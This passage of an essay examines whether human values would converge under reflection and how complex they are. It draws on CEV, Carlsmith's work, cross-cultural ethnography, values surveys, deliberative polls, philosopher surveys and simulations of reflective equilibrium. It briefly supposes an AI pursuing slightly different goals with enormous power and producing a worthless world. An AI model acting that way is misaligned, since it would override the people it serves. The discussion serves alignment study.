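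People may also refuse to follow their better-informed selves. Suppose a man suspects that after many years of honest reflection he would no longer think his partner's interests mattered more than a stranger's. He will probably still buy her a birthday present. If he doesn't care what his reflective self would think, then even if everyone's reflective selves agreed, their agreement wouldn't change what he does.

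Parfit claimed only that people's beliefs about what matters would converge, and none of this counts against that claim. The correct view might well be strange, but strange views may still move people who really understand them. Many people have given up comforts for religions their grandparents would have found bizarre. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think that convergence is more likely if there are moral truths than if there aren't.

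The second premise is harder to reject. Suppose two people both become utilitarians who think that only happiness matters. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences is best, including many that nobody has ever had. If there is no fact about which experience is best, it would be remarkable if they picked the same one. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce such agreement, which they compare to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People would also face similar choices about how to reflect, such as how far a person may move from her original intuitions.

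For this reason they doubt the popular middle position, on which humans would agree with one another but not with aliens. They think it more likely either that something about the world would lead all sorts of reasoners to agree, or that hardly anyone would agree. This conclusion is too strong unless the third premise is true. Human nature can't lead us all to exactly the same values, but it might lead us to similar ones. Two people who agree that torture is terrible but disagree about the ideal form of bliss have converged on something important, unless nearly all the value in the world depends on that bliss.

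### Agreement that ends at the extremes

In the post *CEV* (short for "coherent extrapolated volition"), Armstrong also argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. If we know that one woman is a fundamentalist Christian, another a Marxist and a third an extreme libertarian, we still know little about whether they are polite to waiters, but we can better guess how they vote and which charities they support. If each had complete power to redesign the universe, her ideology might be the most informative thing we could know about her, and her paradise might be hell for the others.

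Carlsmith develops this thought in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from the worry that an AI whose goals differ slightly from ours could produce a worthless world if it pursued them with enormous power. Two measures of value may agree in all the ordinary situations people have met, but disagree when someone searches a much larger range of possibilities for the one that scores highest. Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't also apply to the values of two humans.

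He quotes the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral traditions to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Passengers going from Balboa Park to West Oakland can take any train, because all the lines follow the same route. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. The major moral traditions all tell people to give to charity and not to steal from the poor, because they developed around the same familiar cases, but their ideal worlds have little in common.

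A simple example shows how complete agreement can turn into almost complete disagreement without anyone changing her mind. Let H, P and S be the amounts of health, pleasure and scholarship in the world. One woman's utility function is U1 = 2H + P, and her neighbour's is U2 = 2H + S. A unit of resources produces one unit of any of the three, but health can't go above 5, the point at which everyone is well.

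| Resources | Who decides | H | P | S | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 105 | The woman | 5 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
| 105 | Her neighbour | 5 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

With 5 units, both would spend everything on health, since each unit of it counts double, and an observer would think they had the same values. With 105 units, both would buy 5 units of health, and the woman would then spend the other 100 on pleasure. Her choice scores 2 × 5 + 100 = 110 by her values but only 2 × 5 = 10 by her neighbour's, although he could have scored 110 by choosing for himself.

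The argument works only if the shared wants can be fully satisfied and the others can't. If health had no upper limit, the two would keep agreeing however rich they became. If each could use only 40 units of pleasure or scholarship, 105 units would be enough to give both of them everything they want.

Some real disagreements might survive reflection. Yudkowsky thinks that a future in which people repeated one perfect experience forever would be worth almost nothing, while some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it. People who want to maximise happiness and people who only want to minimise suffering often have similar habits of thought, but the first group's ideal world is full of bliss, while the second group's may be empty. Selfishness is a further obstacle to agreement, since two egoists with identical characters each want the resources for themselves. Carlsmith calls the claim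 that most people's values would nonetheless converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

He doesn't claim to have refuted it. He says someone would need to explain much more carefully when and why two similar measures of value diverge. He also thinks that many people, if they had such power, would make a far better world than one full of paperclips. In the example, the neighbour still gets his 10 for health when the woman decides, which is more than he would get from a machine whose goals included neither health nor scholarship.

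It may also be a mistake to rely on what people say about their ideal worlds. A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that extrapolation should mostly set such fantasies aside and consider how people would respond to concrete situations they were living in. For example, a Marxist who had spent ten years in her paradise might ask for some changes. This is a good answer where people have misjudged what they would like, but it is less helpful for the woman and her neighbour, who could each live happily in their chosen world and still regard the other's as a waste.

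### Whether compromise could be enough

People with different values may be able to get most of what they want without converging. Carlsmith points out that we live together now without knowing what our neighbours would do with absolute power, partly because laws and rival interests keep any of them from getting it. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to act only on the wishes people share. The woman and her neighbour could agree on health and bargain about the rest.

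MacAskill and Moorhouse think bargains like this are the most likely way to reach a very good future. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, he can agree to recycle if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with everyday moral views might be satisfied with the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as much happiness as possible. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill now thinks the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. He used to put it below 1 per cent.

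How well this works depends on what the parties want. If the woman and her neighbour split their spare 100 units equally, each scores 10 + 50 = 60. They would average the same score by tossing a coin for the right to decide, so splitting gains them only certainty. But if she has no use for more than 20 units of pleasure, she can have all 20 and score 30, her maximum, while he spends the other 80 on scholarship and scores 90 out of a possible 110.

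They can also do well if one thing serves both their purposes. Suppose each unit spent on an unusually enjoyable university produces 0.8 units of pleasure and 0.8 of scholarship. Spending all 100 units on it gives each of them 10 + 80 = 90. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such solutions will be common among people whose wants are unlimited and very specific. Compromise may be easiest between people whose concerns are quite different. Two people with different gods can't both be satisfied if each wants everyone to worship theirs, but either could probably reach an agreement with an environmentalist.

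Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of what he owns. Whether or not he gives in, he is worse off than if she had never been there. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied this problem in depth, but they think that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

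Finally, what people get from a bargain depends on how much power they bring to it. If a few people hold nearly all the power, many values may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority can also ban things that only a minority cares about. Before bargaining, people would have to agree on how to divide power, or on what happens if the talks fail, and they may disagree about what is fair for the same reasons they disagree about other things.

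## Evidence on moral agreement

How much people would have to bargain over depends on how much they would still disagree after idealised reflection. Nobody knows, because nobody has observed such reflection, and researchers can only study substitutes. They have compared moral codes from distant societies, followed countries through decades of economic growth, and given voters a long weekend to hear both sides. They have also surveyed professional philosophers and simulated people who revise their views by a fixed rule.

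### Shared morals in 60 societies

Moral tradition is the stand-in with the longest history. Many generations have lived by each tradition and passed on the parts they thought worth keeping. If societies with little contact praise the same things, their agreement is unlikely to be an accident.

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour, including helping relatives and respecting property. The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morals in 60 societies, spread over six regions so that few would share a recent history. A society qualified only if the archive held at least 1,200 pages about it and a trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Coders noted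 whether each of 3,460 paragraphs presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

They found that 961 of the 962 such judgements were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of the Pacific, who, an ethnographer reported, admired open theft because it showed the thief feared nobody. Seven other passages about the Chuuk contained positive judgements of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies where coders found approval | Share of the 60 |
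|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 9 | 15% |

The low figures don't mean that the other societies disapproved, because coders could record a moral only if an ethnographer had written it down. Coders found more of the seven morals in societies with more paragraphs to code. For the last row, they also ignored praise for generosity unless the sharing settled or prevented a dispute.

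Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to search for words associated with each moral. They again found most of the seven morals in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people get their food. The larger sample makes it less likely that the original 60 societies were unusual. But the two studies share an author and an archive, and a word search is a cruder way to tell whether people approve of something.

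Neither result shows how societies rank these morals. Two villages might both teach loyalty to family and loyalty to the village, but if a man learned that his brother had stolen from the village grain store, the first village might expect him to hide his brother and the second might expect him to report him. The coders would have coded both villages the same way. A society that approves of all seven morals could rank them in any of 5,040 orders. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies did rank them differently, with family above group in some and below it in others, but their method couldn't measure this.

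The categories are also broad enough to hide disagreements. "Reciprocity" includes both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise. The category looks unanimous, but earlier research that Curry and colleagues cite found that vengeance by a victim's relatives was legitimate in only 90 of 168 societies. "Property" required only that people not steal from their own group. Societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other, so a society that kept slaves and one that had abolished slavery could both count as respecting property.

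In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Such people are a small minority, but many of them have thought about ethics more than most people. If reflection sometimes leads people to reject a shared moral, widespread morals wouldn't necessarily survive it.

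The theory also gives another reason for caution. Societies that face the same problems might praise the same behaviour only as a means of solving them. A group that no longer needed brave defenders might stop caring about bravery, or might go on admiring it for its own sake. We can't tell which from the ethnographies, because all 60 societies still had to cooperate to get by.

### Countries moving apart

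People's values may become more alike as they grow safer, richer and better educated. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and personal autonomy. Christian Welzel, who developed a similar account, calls self-expression and autonomy emancipative values. He thinks wealth and security encourage these values, which in turn encourage democracy. On this view, the values of poorer countries should come to resemble those of richer ones as the poorer countries develop.

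The World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world in waves since 1981, makes it possible to check whether countries' values converge, using four decades of social change as a stand-in for reflection. By 2022, 76 countries had taken part more than once, with 406,185 respondents between them. One way to measure disagreement between countries is to see how widely their average answers to a question are spread. The averages spread further apart over time on 27 of 40 values. The spread grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61 per cent for euthanasia, and by 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children.

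Between each country's first and most recent survey waves, for example, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Countries' values can move in the same direction while growing further apart. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale in a country that is getting rich, and from 2 to 3 in one that is still poor. Both have moved the way Inglehart predicted, but the gap between them has grown from 2 points to 5. If the poorer country later develops and follows the same path, the gap will close.

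Much of the survey data fits this picture. On the seven values where countries diverged most, Europe, Oceania and the Americas have become steadily more emancipative, while the averages for Asia and Africa have hardly changed. Countries with similar incomes have held similar values throughout the period. The divergence also slowed in the later waves, possibly because some countries were starting to catch up.

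Other findings are harder to explain as differences in the speed of change. In Pakistan, support for childhood obedience rose rather than fell. Income per person grew by a similar amount in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Over the same period, teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. Neighbouring countries have also grown more alike while the world as a whole has grown apart, which suggests that values may be moving toward different endpoints in different regions. Development probably pushes values in a common direction, but other factors also affect them.

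The survey records people's answers but not how they arrived at them, so it isn't strong evidence about reflection, whichever way the countries are moving. An Australian who came to accept divorce may have thought hard about marriage, or she may have got used to the idea after several friends divorced. A Pakistani father who values obedience may have considered the alternatives more carefully than she did.

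### Four days of deliberation

A deliberative poll comes closer to what philosophers mean by reflection, because the participants hear arguments and discuss them at length. One of the largest, America in One Room, brought a representative sample of 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They had briefing papers with the best arguments on each side, and could question experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questionnaires at about the same times but took no part in the discussions.

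Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 that divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of these, while the control group hardly changed. Across all 26, the average gap between the parties shrank by roughly a quarter, from about 3.9 points before the weekend of deliberation to 3.0 after it.

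Voters in both parties became more opposed to admitting fewer refugees, rather than moving towards a midpoint between their positions. Republicans moved further, with support falling from 65 to 34 per cent, while opposition among Democrats rose from 58 to 75 per cent. Democrats moved further on a plan to give every newborn child a government bond. Their support fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and Republican support fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, with ratings rising 13 or 14 points from about 20.

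Deliberation doesn't always have this effect. The parties' averages moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less.

It is unclear how far participants' values changed. Democrats worried about the cost of their more ambitious proposals, and someone who drops a plan because it is expensive may care about poor children as much as before. The shift on refugees may have involved a greater change in values. Fishkin and colleagues report that many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented immigrants, and that these people's situations came up in the discussion. They also note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This weakens the argument that people disagree mainly because they have the facts wrong, since the information alone should then have changed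 their opinions. Discussion may have helped people take in the facts or led them to sympathise with one another. They may also have conformed, although the organisers took no votes and kept the questionnaires confidential.

Most of the change didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and calculated it again in July 2020.

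| Topic | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

When Fishkin and colleagues compared these scores with the control group's, the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear. Participants did vote differently from the control group a year later, which the researchers attribute to the weekend having made them more engaged in politics.

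Fishkin and colleagues don't see the reversal as a problem, because a government that wants to know what informed citizens think can ask them while the arguments are fresh, even if they later forget them and go back to their usual news and friends. A defender of convergence can also discount the reversal, since forgetting an argument doesn't answer it. But the participants went home to a bitter election campaign and heard new arguments there, some of which may have been good. Everyone in Dallas also had the same kind of briefing and the same schedule, so the experiment can't show whether these voters would have reached the same opinions by another route, which individual convergence requires.

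Outside such events, Americans' political opinions have become more polarised. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys, the increase between 1988 and 2024 came mainly from like-minded groups moving further apart between 2008 and 2020. The weekend shows that some of this distance is easy to reduce for a short time, but the parties were still 3 points apart on a ten-point scale at the end of it.

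### What professional philosophers believe

Some philosophers have spent decades thinking about ethics. If long training is a fair proxy for reflection, philosophers should agree more than most people do. The PhilPapers surveys, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, collected professional philosophers' views in 2009 and 2020.

Three of the possible answers were rival theories of what makes actions right. Consequentialists think whether an action is right depends only on how good its results are. Deontologists think some duties, such as keeping promises, hold even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view.

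| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 26 | 32 |
| Consequentialism | 24 | 31 |
| Virtue ethics | 18 | 37 |
| Moral realism | 56 | 62 |
| Moral anti-realism | 28 | 26 |

The apparent rise in support for all three theories is largely due to a change in the survey. In 2020 philosophers could endorse more than one theory, whereas in 2009 those who favoured a combination fell under "other", along with the undecided. This group made up about a third of the total. The rise in moral realism may be genuine, though part of it may come from the wider range of departments surveyed in 2020.

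No theory of right action had the support of even two fifths of the profession in either year. These figures show no sign that philosophers are settling on one theory, despite Parfit's attempt to reconcile the rival traditions. Most philosophers believe that there are moral truths, but they still disagree about what those truths are.

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In 2020 about 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible and 18 per cent thought it permissible. About 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months of pregnancy permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 13 per cent disagreed. But they were almost evenly split on whether it is acceptable to eat meat. This looks like partial convergence, with people reaching the same verdict on some questions for different theoretical reasons.

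It's hard to say how much of this agreement comes from reflection. People choose to become philosophers, and those who do may have opposed the death penalty before they studied ethics. The disagreement is also hard to interpret. Philosophers build their careers partly by criticizing one another's theories, so they may keep up disputes that people who only wanted the truth would have settled. Training doesn't eliminate reasoning errors either. The order in which philosophers read trolley cases affects their answers about as much as it affects other people's.

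### Reflective equilibrium and its simulations

Many of these philosophers use a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until they fit. Suppose she believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to soldiers who are hunting the family in her attic. She could add an exception to her principle, or decide that she should tell the soldiers the truth.

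Philosophers disagree about which judgements a person may start from in reflective equilibrium. Rawls wanted considered judgements, meaning those made in conditions where people usually judge well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also describes a permissive view that allows any opinion.

Philosophers debated the method for decades with only loose descriptions of how it works. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. The simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles that imply other sentences. She has three aims, which can conflict:

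- Account: the theory should imply her commitments and not contradict them.
- Systematicity: a few principles should cover a lot of ground.
- Faithfulness: her commitments should stay close to the ones she began with.

She first picks the theory that scores best on account and systematicity, given her commitments. Then she adjusts her commitments to score best on account and faithfulness, given the theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. According to DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a web page from Betz's research group, the process always reaches such a stopping point. Roughly, every change improves her overall score, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments to try.

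People can each reach a stable view through reflection without reaching the same one. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used simulations to test whether a model of reflective equilibrium brings differing views together. The model increased agreement but didn't lead everyone to a single result.

A simpler example shows how both can be true. Suppose there are three hard cases: pushing one man in front of a trolley to save five people, taking one patient's organs to save five, and framing an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. All three acts are right under the principle "save the most lives" and wrong under the principle "never use a person merely as a means." Each person starts by judging each act right or wrong, adopts whichever principle fits more of her judgments, and then changes any judgment that doesn't fit. There are eight possible sets of initial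 judgments but only two possible final sets. If every initial set is equally likely, the chance that two people have identical views rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2.

But reflection can also make people disagree more. A woman who would push the man but do neither of the other things ends up saying no to everything. Her friend, who would push the man and take the organs, ends up saying yes to everything, so their disagreement grows from one case to all three. Across all possible pairs, people agree on an average of one and a half cases out of three both before and after reflection. Whether reflection increases agreement in this example therefore depends on whether we count people who agree completely or cases on which they agree.

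Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model to study whole communities. They guaranteed that every simulated person would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how people could deliberate, but still found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. This is consistent with Freivogel's findings, since a community can become more united and still be divided among many equilibria. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is best seen as a pluralist account of justification, in which people can be justified in holding different views.

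The simulated people can handle sentences and the logical links between them, but unlike real people, they can't meet a refugee or have a child. Their behaviour also depends on how much weight the programmer gives each aim, which is one reason Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran further numerical tests on models based on the 2021 one. In the example with three cases, every simulated person was willing to give up an answer for a neat principle. If they had cared more about faithfulness, they would have kept all their original answers, and there would have been eight end points instead of two.

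## Whether the mind that produces values limits their complexity

In a simulation of reflective equilibrium, a person's final views follow from the program, her starting commitments and any random numbers the program uses. Anyone with all three can reproduce her views by running the program again, so describing the views never takes much more information than describing the three things that produced them. Q Home's claim that human cognition limits the complexity of human values has the same form. Q Home suggested that the claim is "trivially true", but that depends on what we mean by complex. Its importance depends on how much information goes into a person.

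### The argument from description length

If complexity means description length, the argument has four steps.

1. A person's brain produces her values.
2. Her genes, her experiences and chance events in her development determine what her brain is like.
3. So a program that contained a full record of all three could simulate the brain and print her values.
4. The shortest program that prints her values can't be longer than that one.

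Let K(x) be the description length of x. If V stands for her values, G for her genome, E for her experiences and C for the chance events, then

K(V) ≤ K(G, E, C) + c

where c is the length of the instructions for simulating a brain and reading values off it. The inequality holds because K(V) is by definition the length of the shortest program that prints V, and the simulation is one program that does so, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Arithmetic works the same way. The square of a 50-digit number can have 100 digits, but "square this" followed by the 50 digits describes it completely.

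The constant c is the same for everyone, so it can't contain anything particular to Anna, but it must contain a rule for telling which facts about a brain are its owner's values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this rule can't be derived from her behaviour or from a preference for simplicity. For pursued values, the rule could be short, such as "offer the simulated Anna every pair of options and record what she takes". For endorsed values, the program could ask the simulated Anna which values she endorses.

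For extrapolated values, the program must also simulate the idealised reflection, including any knowledge and thinking power the reflection adds, so the bound grows by the description length of those additions. TristanTrim's improved mind could therefore have more complex preferences than his present brain allows, but not more complex than his present brain and the improvements combined.

Someone could reject the second step by holding that a free choice is neither caused nor random. A person's own choices would then be a further input, and the record would have to include them. But most people who doubt that the mind limits how complex its values can be are thinking of some other kind of complexity, not of free choice.

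### What the inequality leaves open

A short description can take a very long time to carry out. A few pages of code could state the rules of chess and work out who wins from every position with perfect play, but no existing computer could finish running that code. A person who wanted to play perfect chess would have a goal that can be described briefly but that she couldn't reach by calculation.

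Description length also doesn't limit the number of dimensions in a person's values, meaning how many separate things the person weighs. Suppose a woman ranks 1,000 paintings by a single quality that she recognises on sight but can't define. Her taste has one dimension, but if the ranking follows no pattern, describing it takes about 8,530 bits. Her friend scores each of a painting's 1,000 square centimetres by how blue that square is, then adds up the scores. His taste has 1,000 dimensions, but one sentence is enough to describe it.

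Length also doesn't determine how easy something is to understand, since a child can follow a long telephone directory, while a one-line equation can baffle most adults. The inequality therefore doesn't directly support Q Home's original claim that people care only about what they can comprehend.

### What genes contribute

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) arrives at nearly the same figure and calls it a vast overestimate of how much information genes provide for building the brain. Many bases have nothing to do with the brain, and most possible genomes wouldn't produce a working brain.

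The genetic difference between two people takes far less information to describe. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay on how much information is needed to reconstruct a particular person, estimates it at about 125 megabytes given a reference genome, and says it might be only a few megabytes with better methods.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on LessWrong, uses the genome to set an upper limit on the complexity of human values. In its thought experiment, a computer with unlimited power starts with about 10 gigabytes of data, consisting of the genomes of humans and some crops, plus basic facts about chemistry and the climate. The computer could then simulate whole societies and study them to work out what humans value. The post suggests that the human genome's contribution may be ten or a hundred times smaller than its full size.

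This gives a limit on the complexity of what humans tend to value in general, but not of what Anna values. The post leaves out history and social context. Identical twins can come to love different music, and their genomes can't account for the difference. Suppose 1,000 childhood events each leave a person with one of two attitudes. The same genome could then lead to 2^1000 different sets of values, and most would each take about 1,000 bits to describe, on top of the genome. The computer could print all of these sets from the genome and a short program, but someone would still need about 1,000 bits to tell it which set was Anna's.

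Genes may also contain less information about the mind than their size suggests. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that the genome leaves out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Children everywhere see objects fall, so genes don't have to contain a theory of gravity. They also don't have to describe a child's mother if they can make the child attach to whoever looks after it.

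Some values would also be hard for genes to specify directly. To wire in a fear of death, genes would have to connect the brain's fear circuits to the neurons that represent death, but what the child learns determines which neurons those are. It is probably easier for genes to wire in a response to something the senses can detect, such as a sweet taste, and leave the rest to learning. If so, simple inherited rewards can produce complicated values. The complexity comes from experience, which is why the inequality must include E as well as G.

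### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A record holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 a second. Most of the other activities they review have rates between 5 and 18 bits a second, although the rates for speech, reading and recognising objects are about 30 to 50.

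At 10 bits a second, a person who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day produces about 17 billion bits of behaviour, or 2 gigabytes. This limits what someone could learn about her values by watching every choice she makes, but it doesn't limit what her brain holds. For example, she may have a settled view about whether to report a colleague for fraud but never face that decision.

The figure also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. It counts which key the typist presses, because that changes the text, but not how hard she presses it.

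Critics have objected to this way of counting. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). He and J. A. Pruszynski then published a reply titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Cook (2026) mentions the reply in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, but uses Zheng and Meister's figures.

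Walking probably matters little for the study of values, since an observer can learn almost nothing about what a woman cares about from how she keeps her balance. The timing of her actions can matter more. Zheng and Meister treat the exact length of a keystroke as noise, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used how long people took to choose to help separate preferences from mistakes. An observer who noted every hesitation could therefore learn more than the 2 gigabytes.

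Even so, the total would probably not change drastically. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider such estimates accurate to about a factor of ten. At 39 bits a second, the rate measured for speech in 17 languages, a lifetime of behaviour comes to about 8 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister apply the same rate to learning. Someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. If that is right, genes and experience together supply about 5 gigabytes, and the only other input is the chance events in a person's development.

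One objection is that people learn a great deal without noticing. The eyes alone take in about a billion bits a second, and some of this might shape the brain without passing through conscious perception. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw lines at orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

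Two bits may be a fair estimate for stripes, but stripes are about the simplest thing a kitten could learn to see. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton starts from similar numbers and infers that the brain must learn mostly from raw perception. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, but a life lasts only about 10^9 seconds, and he argues that nothing else could supply the roughly 100,000 constraints a second needed to set so many connections. Zheng and Meister instead think the brain has far more capacity than it uses. Until someone can measure how much people learn unconsciously, the 4-gigabyte figure is a guess at how much they learn from experience and can't be treated as a limit.

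We can avoid this dispute by starting from the adult brain. Whatever a person has learned, her values can't take much more information to describe than her brain does now. But estimates of that amount vary even more. *Evolution of the human brain*, a review article, gives a storage capacity of 1.25 terabytes. Zheng and Meister count 5 bits for each synapse and get about 50 terabytes. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports 8,000 terabytes for a model that records every neuron and every connection. It also describes work by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who tested how much people remembered of texts and pictures and concluded that they store only 1 or 2 billion bits in a lifetime.

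| Quantity | Size | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime memory, by Landauer's tests | about 0.2 GB | What people can show they remember |
| Human genome | 0.775 GB | What genes contribute |
| 80 years of behaviour at 10 bits a second | 2 GB | What choices can reveal |
| 100 years of constant learning at 10 bits a second | under 4 GB | What experience contributes, if unconscious learning adds little |
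| Storage capacity in the review article | 1,250 GB | What an adult brain can hold |
| Strengths of all synapses | 50,000 GB | What an adult brain can hold |
| Every neuron and connection | 8,000,000 GB | What an adult brain can hold |

Only the last three rows limit a person's values without a further assumption about how she learns, and they differ by a factor of 6,400. All three are probably far too high as estimates of the values themselves, because most of what her brain stores has little to do with what she cares about. For example, it stores how to ride a bicycle, what thousands of faces look like, and the lyrics of songs she dislikes.

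### Complex values and finite brains

Yudkowsky is known for the thesis that human values are complex. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* states this thesis in terms of description length, meaning that nobody can compress what people care about into a few simple rules. It quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

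The argument for the thesis comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving descendants, but those ancestors evolved many separate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and affection, rather than a single desire for descendants. People still follow these drives even when they have no effect on reproduction. There is therefore no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one another or to a common goal.

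This is compatible with the inequality, since Q Home claims that the complexity of human values has an upper limit and Yudkowsky claims that it is well above zero. If a person's values took a megabyte of text to describe, about the length of a long novel, they would be vastly more complex than "maximise pleasure" but would still take up less than a millionth of the smallest estimate for the adult brain.

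It is harder to say how far above zero the complexity of human values is. Having many separate values doesn't by itself imply a long description. Frankena's list takes fewer than 100 words, but it is enough only for a reader who already knows what friendship and beauty are. A program that started from nothing would need to define them, and the definitions would make up most of its length. A comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* makes a related distinction between describing human values from scratch and describing them to someone who already has a copy of the internet. The second description could be much shorter.

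The post's own estimate is between 100 megabytes and a terabyte. The low figure is based on how much a zookeeper has to read to look after an animal and how much parents need to know to raise a child. The high figure is the size of about 10,000 thick textbooks on medicine, sociology and other subjects. But a textbook that explains how much strychnine will kill a person describes the human body, not human values. A doctor needs that fact to act on her patient's wish to live, but the wish itself takes much less space to describe. Including medicine is still reasonable for the post's purpose, which is to estimate how much an AI system would need to know to treat people well.

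Yudkowsky also argues that values are fragile, meaning that leaving out even one could make the future worthless. For example, a future in which people repeat one perfect experience forever might lack only novelty, yet it could still be worthless. The LessWrong Wiki compares leaving out one value to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's telephone number, which won't reach someone 90 per cent like your friend.

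Complexity and fragility are separate, though. A ten-digit telephone number takes only about 33 bits to describe but is useless if one digit is wrong, while a novel takes millions of bits and can survive hundreds of misprints. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that values are more like the novel, because in fields such as parenting and medicine a few basic points matter enormously and most of the rest is detail. This seems right about the details, but novelty could be one of the basic points. The example of the endless experience depends on leaving out that value entirely, not on getting a small part of it wrong.

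### Whether values have few dimensions

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post about how AI systems might learn what people want, argues that human values can be learned only if they have few dimensions. It suggests that evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that a tiny genetic change could alter behaviour. On this view, the inconsistency in people's choices is a side effect of this narrowing and may be good news, because simpler values are easier to learn.

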